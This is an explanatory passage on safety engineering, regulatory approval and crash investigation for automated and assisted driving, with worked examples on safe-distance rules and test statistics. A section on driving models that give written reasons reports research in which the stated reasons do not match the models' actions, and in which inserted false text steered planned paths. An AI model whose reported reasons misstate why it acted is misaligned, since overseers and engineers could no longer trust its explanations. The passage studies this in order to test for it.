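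In an ISO 26262 hazard analysis, engineers rate how badly a fault could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily people could avoid the harm. Together the ratings set an integrity level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development. The last rating, controllability, depends directly on drivers. Suppose a fault stops a Level 2 system from braking for motorway traffic, but the driver can still brake with the pedal. If the other two ratings are at their highest, the hazard gets level C when 90 to 99 percent of drivers could be expected to avoid the harm, and level D when fewer could.

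An engineer who rates a hazard as controllable is making a claim about what drivers know and how quickly they act. Because 30 percent of drivers hit the inflatable car on the test track, this hazard would belong in the hardest class to control. An engineer who had never read the research on drivers might well rate it as easier to control.

Safety engineers then turn the hazards into numerical **requirements**. If the company tolerates one collision with a stopped vehicle per 100 million km, and its cars come up behind a stopped vehicle every 1,000 km, the system may fail in no more than one encounter in 100,000. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated vehicle-level risk into targets like this, and argues that the older standards don't provide a way to do so for Level 3 systems. Without such a target, a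 machine-learning engineer can measure a network's error rate but can't tell whether it is low enough.

During **validation**, the test engineer has to show that the system meets the target. At 95 percent confidence, that takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure, or 300 million km of driving. If camera and radar can each detect the fire engine, and their errors are unrelated, the system can meet the target even if each sensor misses about one stopped vehicle in 316. Roughly 950 encounters without a miss would be enough to show that each sensor is that reliable.

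Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use redundant sensing to reduce the testing needed. Working at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, they aim for one fatality per billion hours but say that checking their sensing would need only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The saving depends on the sensors' errors being unrelated. Fog affects a camera much more than a radar, but both could miss an overturned trailer. The safety engineer has to ask how often both sensors fail together, because the camera and radar teams can each report excellent results without knowing this.

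### Building the safety case

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One branch of it might look like this:

- **Claim:** On motorways in daylight, the car hits a stopped vehicle less than once per 100 million km.
- **Sub-claim on perception:** The software recognises stopped vehicles at least 140 metres away. The evidence is a set of error rates by weather, light and vehicle type.
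- **Sub-claim on braking:** Once the software has recognised the vehicle, the car stops in time. The evidence is a calculation and brake tests on dry and wet roads.
- **Sub-claim on limits:** The car does not drive itself at night. The evidence is a test of the function that prevents it.

The argument matters as much as the evidence, because excellent brake tests don't show that the car will stop in time if the software recognises the fire engine too late, at 50 metres. A reader should also be able to find what would prove the claim wrong, such as a group of vehicles missing from the tests.

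According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers following ISO/PAS 8800's lifecycle are supposed to start on the safety argument and the requirements before data management and model development. A company that writes the argument only after training will be tempted to claim whatever its existing tests show.

UL 4600 prompts the company to consider long lists of things that could go wrong, but it sets no driving test that a car must pass, so a great deal depends on the judgment of the people who write and assess the safety case. ISO 26262 requires companies to ensure that staff have the skills for their safety responsibilities and that important work is independently reviewed. General experience isn't enough. A safety engineer who has spent twenty years on brakes may accept an accuracy figure of 99.99 percent without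 asking whether the test pictures came from the same journeys as the training pictures. A machine-learning engineer would probably ask, but may not know which errors could kill somebody. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) reports an earlier call for the two professions to work more closely together. It also notes that AMLAS, a method for arguing that trained components are safe, doesn't fully explore how its arguments fit into the case for the whole system.

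### A readable rule around an unreadable planner

Engineers can sometimes limit what a trained network is able to do without understanding how it works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. One rule gives the minimum distance that a car must keep from the car in front:

$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{accel}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{accel})^2}{2b_{own}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{front}}$$

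Here $v_r$ is the speed of the car behind, $v_f$ the speed of the car in front, and $\rho$ the response time. The car behind may accelerate at up to $a_{accel}$ during the response time and then brakes at $b_{own}$ or harder. The car in front brakes at $b_{front}$ or less. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 3 m/s². The car behind brakes at 4 m/s² and the car in front at 8 m/s².

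1. During the response time, the car behind covers 15 metres plus 0.4 metres from accelerating.
2. It is now travelling at 31.5 m/s and needs another 124.0 metres to stop.
3. The car in front needs 56.3 metres to stop.
4. The minimum distance is 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres.

A trained planner may propose any manoeuvre. A short hand-written program calculates the distance many times a second, and if the gap to the car in front is less than 83 metres, it overrules the planner and brakes. An engineer can read that program in an afternoon and doesn't need to know why the planner proposed driving closer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows the rule will not run into the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed.

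People who know nothing about neural networks can also argue over the rule's assumptions. For example, somebody had to choose 8 m/s² as the hardest the car in front could brake. If the program assumed this car could stop instantly, ours would have to stay 139 metres behind it, which is hardly possible in normal traffic. The developers think regulators should help set the assumptions, since these numbers determine how much risk drivers impose on one another.

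The proof assumes that the measurements are correct. In the table, our car approaches the stopped fire engine at 30 m/s, with 150 metres in view.

| What perception reports | What the rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle standing still in this lane | Requires 139 metres | The car stops in time |
| A vehicle moving at 30 m/s in this lane | Requires 83 metres | The car brakes late and, at 4 m/s², hits the fire engine at about 68 km/h |
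| A vehicle in the next lane | Requires no gap in this lane | The car does not brake |
| Nothing | Requires nothing | The car does not brake |

A position error of about one metre can put a vehicle in the wrong lane, according to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*. The program works correctly in all four rows, so an engineer who checked only the program would find nothing wrong.

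The rule at least helps perception engineers decide which errors to worry about. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that failing to recognise an object 50 metres off the side of the road doesn't matter, because the rule would not have required the car to respond to it.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists slopes, bends, worn tyres and overheated brakes among the things that change how quickly a car can stop. If our car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, it needs nearly 125 metres instead of 83.

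They also found a gap in the formula, which compares where the two vehicles stop but not where they are on the way. Suppose a car at 30 m/s comes up behind a lorry at 20 m/s. The car can brake at 8 m/s² and the lorry at only 4 m/s². If the car doesn't accelerate during its half-second response, the formula gives a safe gap of 21 metres. The car's calculated stopping point is just behind the lorry's, but the car would hit the lorry while both were still moving. The original proof assumed that the car behind has the weaker brakes, so it was correct but didn't cover this case. Koopman and colleagues could find and correct the problem because the rule was written down.

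### One network from camera to steering

The distance rule requires the positions and speeds of the other vehicles. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering may never produce a list of vehicles. Engineers disagree about whether to allow such a design, and if so, on what conditions.

One answer is to require a design that people can explain. ITF recommends that AI systems show how specific inputs led to specific decisions, so that identified risks do not recur. An engineer who knows whether the car failed to detect a fire engine or wrongly predicted that it would move can tell whether to work on the perception module or the prediction module. But dividing the software into modules doesn't explain everything, because the perception module is usually a trained network itself.

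Others would judge the car by how it drives, much as passengers judge a taxi driver without examining the driver's brain. This is reasonable for common situations, which engineers can test thousands of times, but works badly for rare ones. A car that averages one fatal crash per million hours has about a 37 percent chance of completing a million test hours without one. Companies may also tune their software to familiar tests, which is why ITF wants authorities to keep updating and randomising them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the public evidence for single-network designs still consists mostly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees.

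Engineers can also let the network drive within limits that a separate program enforces, as in the RSS example. Such limits can prevent bad behaviour that penalties during training only make less likely. Many research systems don't have them yet. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that VAD, a well-known single-network design, is trained with planning constraints, but nothing enforces them once the car is driving.

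Limits seem the best of the three for dangers that engineers can describe in advance, such as following too closely. Using them still requires understanding perception, because the checking program needs its own reliable source of distances and speeds. If it relies on the network it is supposed to check, both can miss the same fire engine. The guarantees also have conditions. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) presents a filter that blends in braking as the room to stop runs out, but its guarantee holds only while the assumptions about the operational design domain are true. Somebody still has to test those assumptions, so limits reduce testing but don't replace it.

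### Driving models that give reasons

Some recent networks seem to offer an easier kind of explanation. They use camera images to produce both a path and a written reason for it, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." *Alpamayo-R1* presents such a system, and NVIDIA reports that additional training made the system's reasons 37 percent more consistent with its actions.

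A stated reason can be consistent with the car's path without being true. The text may influence the path, or the network may produce both from the same images without either affecting the other. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) observes that some designs do the latter. Researchers can distinguish the two by replacing the text and checking whether the path changes.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasons driving models give match how they drive, using a simulator at Uber AV Labs. The reasons given by a model called ORION usually matched its driving, and matched it better than those of two Alpamayo models. But ORION was apparently not responding to the meaning of the text. When the researchers took a text that made ORION slow down and shuffled its words into nonsense, the shuffled text slowed the car just as much. Repeating the single word "depicts"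 had nearly twice the effect.

Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, did respond to the meaning of the reasons. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a false reason about a car ahead while the road was empty, the model travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds. The simulated images differed from its training images, which may have made it rely more on text, so the effect is probably smaller on real roads.

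Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real driving to measure how far the car's path moved when they changed the meaning of each model's reason. They subtracted the movement caused by only rewording the reason and, for scale, compared the result with the movement caused by blanking out the cameras. They also checked whether the car ended up on the left or right when the model's reason was for going that way.

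| | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing the meaning, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras | Between about 0.5 and 8 percent | Between about 14 and 19 percent |
| Paths that ended on the stated side | 187 of 202 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's reasons usually gave the right direction but had little influence on it. Alpamayo 1.5's reasons had more influence but predicted the direction no better than chance. This result may look worse than it is because the researchers measured which side the path ended on, and a car that moves slightly left within its lane still ends up to the right if the road bends right. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about seven metres apart, so many of them may have been full turns, which are easier to match.

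A model can also give a sensible-sounding but false reason for a dangerous path. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, false written information about the car's situation. The model described the scene correctly but then planned a path that followed the false information. An engineer reading only the description would have concluded that the false information had no effect.

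These models are also not especially good at identifying causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Most questions had only two possible answers, yet the best model got 70.6 percent right and four did worse than chance. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan more accurate paths.

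Written reasons can still be useful if engineers test them. If the stated reason for slowing down is a stopped truck, they can remove the truck from the images and run the model again. When Manalu and colleagues did this, the new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, but the new paths did not always match the new reasons. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes that the car also check for such mismatches while driving. That check would catch a model that outputs "turn left" and then steers right, but ORION would often pass because its written reasons usually agreed with its driving. A safety case should not treat a written reason as evidence of why the car acted until engineers have run tests like these.

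### What to check again after an update

When an engineer corrects a function in hand-written code, such as the braking function, the records that link requirements, functions and tests also show which tests to repeat. These records are not completely reliable, because an apparently harmless change can affect a distant part of the system, but they give the test engineer a place to start.

A trained network provides no such map. Ullrich and colleagues explain that further training changes the network's numbers, which makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. Training the network to recognise overturned trailers may make it worse at recognising motorcycles. In the earlier table, the network missed 38 vehicles, 20 of them at night in the rain. A new version that missed only 30 would look better, even if 28 of those misses were at night in the rain.

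Some changes also invalidate knowledge held by a different team.

| Change | What may no longer be true | Who has to look again |
|---|---|---|
| More training for the perception network | Its error rates in every condition | Machine-learning and test engineers |
| A larger, slower network | The half-second response time in the distance rule | System architect and safety engineer |
| Cheaper tyres | The assumed braking of 4 m/s² | Safety and test engineers |
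| Permission to drive at night | The hazard analysis and the choice of tests | Everyone, including the manager |
| New wording on a Level 2 display | The assumption that drivers will take over in time | Safety engineer |

Switching to the larger network is particularly easy to get wrong. If it recognises more vehicles but takes 0.2 seconds longer, the response time rises from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, and the minimum distance in the worked example grows from 83 to 94 metres. The perception team sees only an improvement, and the distance program still passes all its tests because nobody has changed it. Unless the architect realises that the distance program needs the new response time, the car will follow 11 metres too closely.

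A company that relied on mileage alone could not repeat every test after every update. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that demonstrating their safety target would take 30 billion miles of driving, and that changing a single line of planning code would mean starting again. Engineers instead replay recorded journeys, retest known failures and run simulations, then test on the road whatever those methods cannot settle. They should also keep some recordings away from the people training the network, or it may gradually improve on the tests without improving much in other situations.

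Engineers can also learn from cars already on the road. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that logs violations of its safety limits, which engineers can use to improve the model or the limits. If the number of alarms falls after an update, the software may be making fewer mistakes, or the update may have changed it so that the monitor no longer detects them. Engineers have to examine some journeys without alarms to find out which.

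An update may also come from outside the company. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for the large language models that carmakers are beginning to put in vehicles, and examines what responsibilities safety specialists and the models' suppliers have to each other. A supplier should at least tell the carmaker before changing the model, because otherwise the car may end up running different software from the version the manager approved for release.

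## Approving a self-driving system

A manager's signature on the release means that the company considers its car safe enough. Some countries also require approval from outside the company before the car goes on sale. In the European Union and Japan, a public authority examines the design first. In the United States, the manufacturer declares that the car meets federal standards, and the authority usually gets involved only afterwards.

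Officials in both systems know far less about the software than the people who built it. They don't need to know as much, since nobody at the company can understand all of the software either. But they do need to know enough about how driving software can fail that they notice when the company leaves something out of its explanation.

### Permission beforehand or checks afterwards

Under type approval, the manufacturer applies to an authority, supplies documents and a sample vehicle, and may not sell that type of car until the authority approves it. The authority can run the tests itself or use a **technical service**, a testing organisation it has designated.

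In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover brakes, lights, airbags and much else. NHTSA can later test cars, investigate defects and order recalls. No federal standard yet sets how well an automated driving system must drive, although NHTSA has begun work on one. A company that certifies a driverless taxi is therefore not certifying how well it drives, including whether it stops for a fire engine.

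| | Type approval | US self-certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the car may go on sale | The authority | The manufacturer |
| What the authority examines beforehand | Documents, a vehicle and test results | Usually nothing, unless the car needs an exemption |
| When officials need to understand the software | Before the first sale, and again after important changes | When they suspect a defect or receive a request for an exemption |

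NHTSA examines self-driving vehicles in advance mainly when their makers request exemptions from safety standards. A taxi without a steering wheel, for example, may violate standards written for cars that have one, so its maker has to request an exemption. One way to get it is to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA publishes the application, invites comments and then decides.

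In July 2026 the agency admitted that its traditional process for these applications was too slow for automated vehicles, partly because it had to go back to applicants with questions so often. It now gives a company permission for what its vehicles can already do, such as driving slowly in a small area, and changes the terms as the system develops. It has also published guidance on what information to include, so that it has fewer questions to ask.

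The staged approach makes sense because officials no longer have to imagine what the software might be doing in five years. The drop in questions is harder to judge. It does no harm if officials were only asking for missing paperwork, but some of their questions might have exposed gaps in the company's reasoning.

### What an assessor gets to see

Annex 3 of UN Regulation 171 describes how an authority examines a Level 2 system. Suppose that a manufacturer applies for approval of a motorway system that may miss a stopped fire engine. The examination goes roughly as follows:

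1. The manufacturer hands over a formal package. It explains each function simply, lists everything the system senses and controls, and states the limits within which the system works.
2. It opens its confidential analysis for inspection. These files stay with the company, so the assessor may have to read them at its offices.
3. It explains the outline of the software architecture and names the methods and tools its engineers used.
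4. The assessor inspects the failure analysis and the plans and results of the company's own tests.
5. The assessor audits the **safety management system**, the processes by which the manufacturer finds, controls and monitors risk over the life of the product.
6. The authority simulates a fault in at least one part of the system and checks how the car responds.
7. The authority performs or witnesses tests on a track and, where the type of feature calls for it, in real traffic in at least one country.

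UNECE wants the documents to be "brief", but they must also show that experts from every field involved took part in the design. The authority has to keep the formal package available for at least ten years after production ends.

The outline in step 3 can be a diagram with boxes for the camera, the radar, perception, planning and the brakes, and arrows for the signals between them. The whole trained network may be one box, and the annex doesn't require source code. An assessor can still learn a good deal from such a diagram, such as whether the Level 2 system and the automatic emergency braking rely on the same camera. If they do, the emergency braking is a much weaker backup than it sounds.

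### The failure analysis

The manufacturer has to show how the car will behave if any single hazard or fault occurs. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose among established methods. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers take a part, such as the radar, and work out what happens if it stops sending data. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work backwards to its possible causes. For a collision with a stopped vehicle, these might include the software detecting the vehicle too late or not at all, the brakes failing, and the driver not stepping in.

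An assessor who follows the "never detected" branch should find an entry for software that discards a working radar's echoes from stationary objects. An analysis that starts with broken parts could easily omit this case, because nothing has broken. UNECE requires the authority to confirm that the manufacturer has considered such cases, in which a system without faults misreads its surroundings. The authority must also check that the analysis covers foreseeable misuse by the driver, interactions with other vehicle systems, and cyberattacks.

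The authority checks selected hazards and faults, rather than every entry, to establish that the manufacturer's explanation is "understandable, logical" and that the manufacturer has completed a suitable programme of tests.

That standard depends heavily on who is reading. An assessor who knows little about neural networks may reject a good explanation as incomprehensible or, more likely, accept a weak one because it sounds expert. An argument can also be logically sound and still miss cases, as the original proof of the safe-distance rule did by leaving out cars with better brakes than the vehicle in front.

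The table gives some hypothetical claims and the questions a good assessor might ask.

| The manufacturer's claim | The assessor's question | Knowledge behind the question |
|---|---|---|
| If the radar fails, the camera still detects vehicles ahead | Which vehicles do both of them miss? | Two sensors can have the same weakness |
| The network recognises 99.9 percent of stopped vehicles | From how far away, and did the test pictures come from the same journeys as the training pictures? | How engineers train and test networks |
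| The driver will brake if the car does not | How many drivers did so in your experiments, and how soon? | Research on drivers |
| The car cannot be switched on in heavy rain | How does it measure rain, and what happens if the rain starts later? | The limits of the system's own checks |

None of these questions requires the assessor to read code, and code would not answer the second or third. But someone who doesn't know how the software works would struggle to think of the first two. The assessor needs this knowledge in less detail than a safety engineer at the company does, but has to apply it to a system somebody else built.

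### One fault and a few test runs

To simulate an internal fault, the authority feeds false signals into a component. It might make the radar appear to have failed, then check that the car warns the driver and stops assisting, as the documents predict. The check has to include things that affect the driver, such as the warning and how easily the car can be controlled.

UNECE requires a simulated fault in at least one component and tells authorities not to simulate several failures at once. So if the car's safety depends on the camera and the radar never failing together, the assessor has to check that by reviewing documents. A simulated fault also cannot reveal the problem with the fire engine, because no component fails in that case. The test mainly shows whether the manufacturer's documents match the real car.

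The manufacturer declares the highest speed at which its system can avoid hitting a stationary vehicle on a motorway without help from the driver. It may claim this ability only if the car succeeds in at least 90 percent of the corresponding tests. The authority runs the basic track test twice and, if one run fails, runs it a third time. The car passes if it succeeds twice.

If $p$ is the chance that the car succeeds in any one run, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing is:

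$$p^2 + 2p^2(1-p)$$

A car that avoids the vehicle 90 percent of the time has about a 97 percent chance of passing the test, but one that avoids it only 70 percent of the time still has about a 78 percent chance. To be 95 percent confident from track tests alone that a car avoids the vehicle at least 90 percent of the time, the authority would need to see 29 successful runs in a row. It relies on the manufacturer's records instead, so it needs someone who can judge their quality.

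The target in a test is normally an ordinary mass-produced vehicle or a soft dummy that looks like a vehicle to the sensors. The authority can vary the type of target, its position in the lane and the curve of the road, and it may add other tests. An assessor who has read about fire engines and overturned trailers will choose different tests from one who has not.

### The rules adopted on 24 June 2026

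Approval of a Level 2 system can rely on the driver to make up for what the system misses. Approving an automated driving system requires a stronger argument. In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for such systems. It voted on essentially the same requirements twice because countries belong to two treaties.

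| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties taking part | 13 countries in favour, including the United States, Canada and China |
| Effect of an approval | Other countries applying the regulation accept it | No mutual recognition |
| How it becomes binding | Through the treaty, for countries that have not opted out | Through each country's own law |

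The voting figures come from CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. After the June vote, a United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, at the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) had reported that entry into force would take about a month, but the notice sets the legal timetable.

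The text is settled. GlobalAutoRegs lists the last changes made before the vote. They filled in numbers and references and amended the requirements on fallback and data recording. None of the listed changes concerns authorities' competence.

The global version leaves more to each government. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries are expected to start incorporating all or part of the regulation into national law, and must give a written reason if they decide they cannot. The United States could therefore adopt the technical requirements and keep self-certification. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and safety management systems among the possible chapters of NHTSA's updated voluntary guidance.

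### Four kinds of evidence

Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to provide evidence about the company as well as the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises the requirements as a safety management system, testing by several methods, a safety case, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

An audit of the management system might have found that Uber had no dedicated safety manager. For this audit, the assessor needs to understand organisations more than software. The assessor could check only that the right documents exist, such as a training plan, which Uber had. One proposal for the official guidance, described by GlobalAutoRegs, would delete a sentence saying that companies should actively develop competence through structured training, and refer instead to "the existence and maintenance" of training plans.

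The safety case has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the draft guidance lets manufacturers choose how to make the comparison. A manufacturer might compare crash rates, or model how quickly such a driver would brake. The guidance does not rank these methods, so the assessor has to judge whether the chosen one suits the car and its roads.

Companies will do much of their testing in simulation, which is useful only if the simulator behaves like the real world. If a simulated car brakes to a stop in 70 metres and the real one takes 78 on the same surface, every near miss in the simulator's records needs to be rechecked. Regulation 171 already requires manufacturers to compare simulated results with physical tests and to show that the simulator is valid for the situation being tested. A simulator that models braking accurately may still show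 fire engines that are much easier to recognise than real ones.

After approval, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The authority can then find out whether the claims it accepted were true, provided that somebody there compares the reports with the original safety case.

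*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. The flexibility is reasonable, since companies could tune their software to a fixed list of tests. But it requires officials to know more, because judging a safety case includes noticing when a necessary test was never run, which is harder than checking whether a car stopped before the dummy.

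Some details are still unsettled. In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that parts of Regulation 185 contain requirements but no instructions for assessing them. Japan asked for work on systems that use a single network from camera to steering, because their behaviour is hard to explain and their errors are hard to reproduce. The Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their data, training and model changes, so that authorities would not have to test or reapprove every new version of a network. That would save a lot of work, but a company can follow a good process and still train a network that misses overturned trailers. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, seems right to call the rules the start of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

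### Who is qualified to assess

Regulation 157, on Level 3 lane keeping, requires its auditors to have the necessary technical and administrative knowledge. In particular, they must be competent to assess work under the safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and able to connect this work with cybersecurity. They demonstrate their competence through qualifications or equivalent training records.

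These requirements for assessors are sensible, but they leave out trained networks. ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for such networks, was published three years after Regulation 157 came into force. An assessor could meet every requirement and still not know to ask where the test images came from.

Paragraph 17 of Regulation 185 covers the competence of authorities. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the paragraph would also apply to authorities that only receive an approval granted elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) records the United Kingdom representative's answer that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval. This was one delegation's reading and not a ruling.

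Requiring every receiving country to have its own experts in driving software would keep many from taking part and defeat much of the purpose of mutual recognition. Australia, for example, belongs to the 1958 Agreement without issuing type approvals. But relying on another country's approval means that one authority's mistake can reach dozens of countries, some of which have nobody able to notice it. Manufacturers can also choose where to apply, and may be tempted to pick the authority that asks the fewest questions.

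GlobalAutoRegs describes guidance for cybersecurity approvals under which an authority uploads information to a shared database at least 14 days before granting a first approval, so that other authorities can comment. A similar procedure for automated driving could let a country with strong expertise challenge an approval before it takes effect everywhere. Two weeks is very little time to study a safety case, but it might be enough to question a gap in testing, such as a lack of tests at night.

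Experts have also drafted guidance for authorities on what evidence to look for, but the forum is not due to vote on it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The first applications under Regulation 185 could arrive before then. The qualifications of authorities and technical services are still an open issue in separate talks about replacing physical tests with simulation in other vehicle rules.

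### Why driving more miles does not settle it

Officials could avoid most of this judgement if companies could drive until the numbers proved their cars safe. American roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. If deaths occur at random at a rate $r$, the chance of driving $m$ miles without one is $e^{-rm}$. To be 95 percent confident that its car is no deadlier than average, a company with no deaths on record needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

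$$m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} = \frac{3.00}{1.2 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 250 \text{ million miles}$$

Early federal estimates for 2025 put the rate closer to 1.1, which raises the distance to about 270 million miles. A hundred test cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need 34 years to cover even the smaller distance.

They would probably not finish with a clean record, either. The table shows what would happen over 250 million miles.

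| The car's true death rate | Expected deaths | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the average | 6 | 0.2% |
| Equal to the average | 3 | 5% |
| Half the average | 1.5 | 22% |
| One-tenth of the average | 0.3 | 74% |

A car that would halve the number of deaths therefore fails this test nearly four times out of five. A company can continue testing after a death, but one death raises the required distance to about 395 million miles.

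Large commercial fleets can cover such distances. Three thousand taxis each driving 200 miles a day would pass 250 million miles in about 14 months. But by then the authority has already let them onto the road, and the software has changed. If the company updates it monthly, each version covers about 18 million miles. A version twice as deadly as the average driver would have about a 64 percent chance of causing no deaths in that month.

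The average for human drivers is also a questionable benchmark. It includes drunk drivers, motorcyclists and dark country roads, while a self-driving taxi may operate only in a city with good weather. ITF warns that simple comparisons with human-driven vehicles cause difficulties in certification. It recommends comparing like with like and checking how risk shifts between groups of people. For example, a fleet could reduce total deaths but kill more cyclists.

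Under European Union rules, the manufacturer proposes its own criterion for acceptable risk. The European Commission regulation on fully automated vehicles gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example. To show that its system meets this rate, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of operation without a death, or 900 million miles at an average of 30 mph. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the figure is only an illustration. The manufacturer may count deaths per hour, per kilometre or per trip, but must justify its choice and compare its vehicle with similar transport services.

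Whether a safety target is set per hour or per mile can make a big difference. At one death per 10 million hours, a shuttle averaging 10 mph would have one death per 100 million miles, and a car averaging 60 mph would have one per 600 million. An assessor who doesn't convert hours to miles might accept a target for the shuttle that sounds strict but is only slightly better than the American average for all vehicles.

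### Where to keep the expertise

An authority can employ its own experts, rely on outside assessors, or approve cars more freely and watch what happens.

An approval authority's own experts have no commercial interest in the result, and they see applications from several companies. Somebody who found a missing night test in one safety case will look for it in the next. But these experts are hard to hire, because a machine-learning engineer who can find the gaps in a company's evidence could probably earn more by working for the company. ITF concludes that public authorities and their staff must keep building knowledge and skills, and calls this a challenge because the skills are concentrated in the private sector.

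NHTSA lost roughly a quarter of its staff in 2025, when the government offered employees money to leave. It has an Office of Automation Safety, with a division for exemptions. From 2016 to 2025 the agency issued exemptions for research and demonstrations covering more than 460 imported automated vehicles, in over 360 projects. That is a modest number of vehicles but many separate projects to understand, and the agency says it usually goes back and forth with each applicant. Total headcount is a crude measure of whether it can do this well, because five people who understand trained networks may matter more than fifty who know about headlamps, though a team that small could be gone within a year.

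An outside technical service can share scarce expertise among several authorities by employing specialists who would have too little to do at any one of them. But the manufacturer often pays for the assessment, and an assessor known for asking awkward questions may get less work. The authority also has to understand the assessor's report well enough to send it back if it is inadequate. Before the Boeing 737 Max crashes, the American aviation regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand the new control system it was approving.

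An authority that relies on **outcome data**, or records of what the cars do in use, needs less knowledge at the start. The United States comes closest to this model because it requires crash reports instead of advance approval. ITF recommends that companies also report how far and in what environments their vehicles drive, since a crash count means little unless the authority knows how much driving it covers.

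Crash data arrive only after people have been hurt, so regulators also look for earlier signs of danger. The European Commission has used an American dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test measures such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this measure scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving. This means roughly that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would rank the crash as more dangerous 88 percent of the time. Regulators could therefore notice a fleet that keeps following too closely before it hits anyone. But the measure works only if the distance is correct. If the distance comes from the car's own perception, a fire engine that the software failed to detect will not appear in the data.

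Outcome data help reveal common problems but are little help in deciding whether to allow a new system. Outside assessors can supply knowledge that an authority lacks. To use either, the authority still needs somebody on its staff who can recognise a bad answer, so the most defensible arrangement is probably a small permanent team that hires outsiders for the detail and uses the data to check its past decisions. American officials need the same ability, though they may use it only after the cars are on sale.

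Authorities could also test their assessors by giving them a safety case with a few deliberate gaps, such as a missing set of night tests or two supposedly independent sensors that share a power supply, and counting how many gaps they find. This would be a better check than training records, which show only that a person attended a course.

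## Investigating a crash

An assessor who approves a car has to judge how it will behave on roads it has not yet driven. Crash investigators have the narrower task of explaining why a particular car, running a particular version of the software, hit a fire engine, for example. They have more evidence than the assessor, but much of it is stored on a computer that the manufacturer designed, in files that only the manufacturer may be able to read.

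After a crash, how well people must understand the car's software depends on what they have to decide. A safety investigator wants to prevent the next crash, a regulator has to decide whether every car of that type has a defect, and a court has to decide who pays.

### From the wreck to an explanation

Suppose a Level 2 car hits the stopped fire engine at close to motorway speed. The investigation goes roughly as follows:

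1. Secure the data. Investigators stop the insurer from scrapping the car, copy its memory before anyone restarts the computer, and ask the manufacturer to keep whatever the car sent to its servers.
2. Identify the software version that was running, because an update the week before or after may have changed how the car treats stopped vehicles.
3. Reconstruct what the software perceived and planned, second by second, and what the driver did.
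4. Test the explanation by replaying the recorded camera and radar data through the same software.
5. Decide whether the fault lies in the code, the design, the driver's conduct or the rules that allowed the car on that road.

| Step | What outsiders can do alone | What they need from the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the data | Hold the car and read its event data recorder, which usually stores a few seconds of speed, braking and accelerator use | Files on its servers, and tools to read the driving computer |
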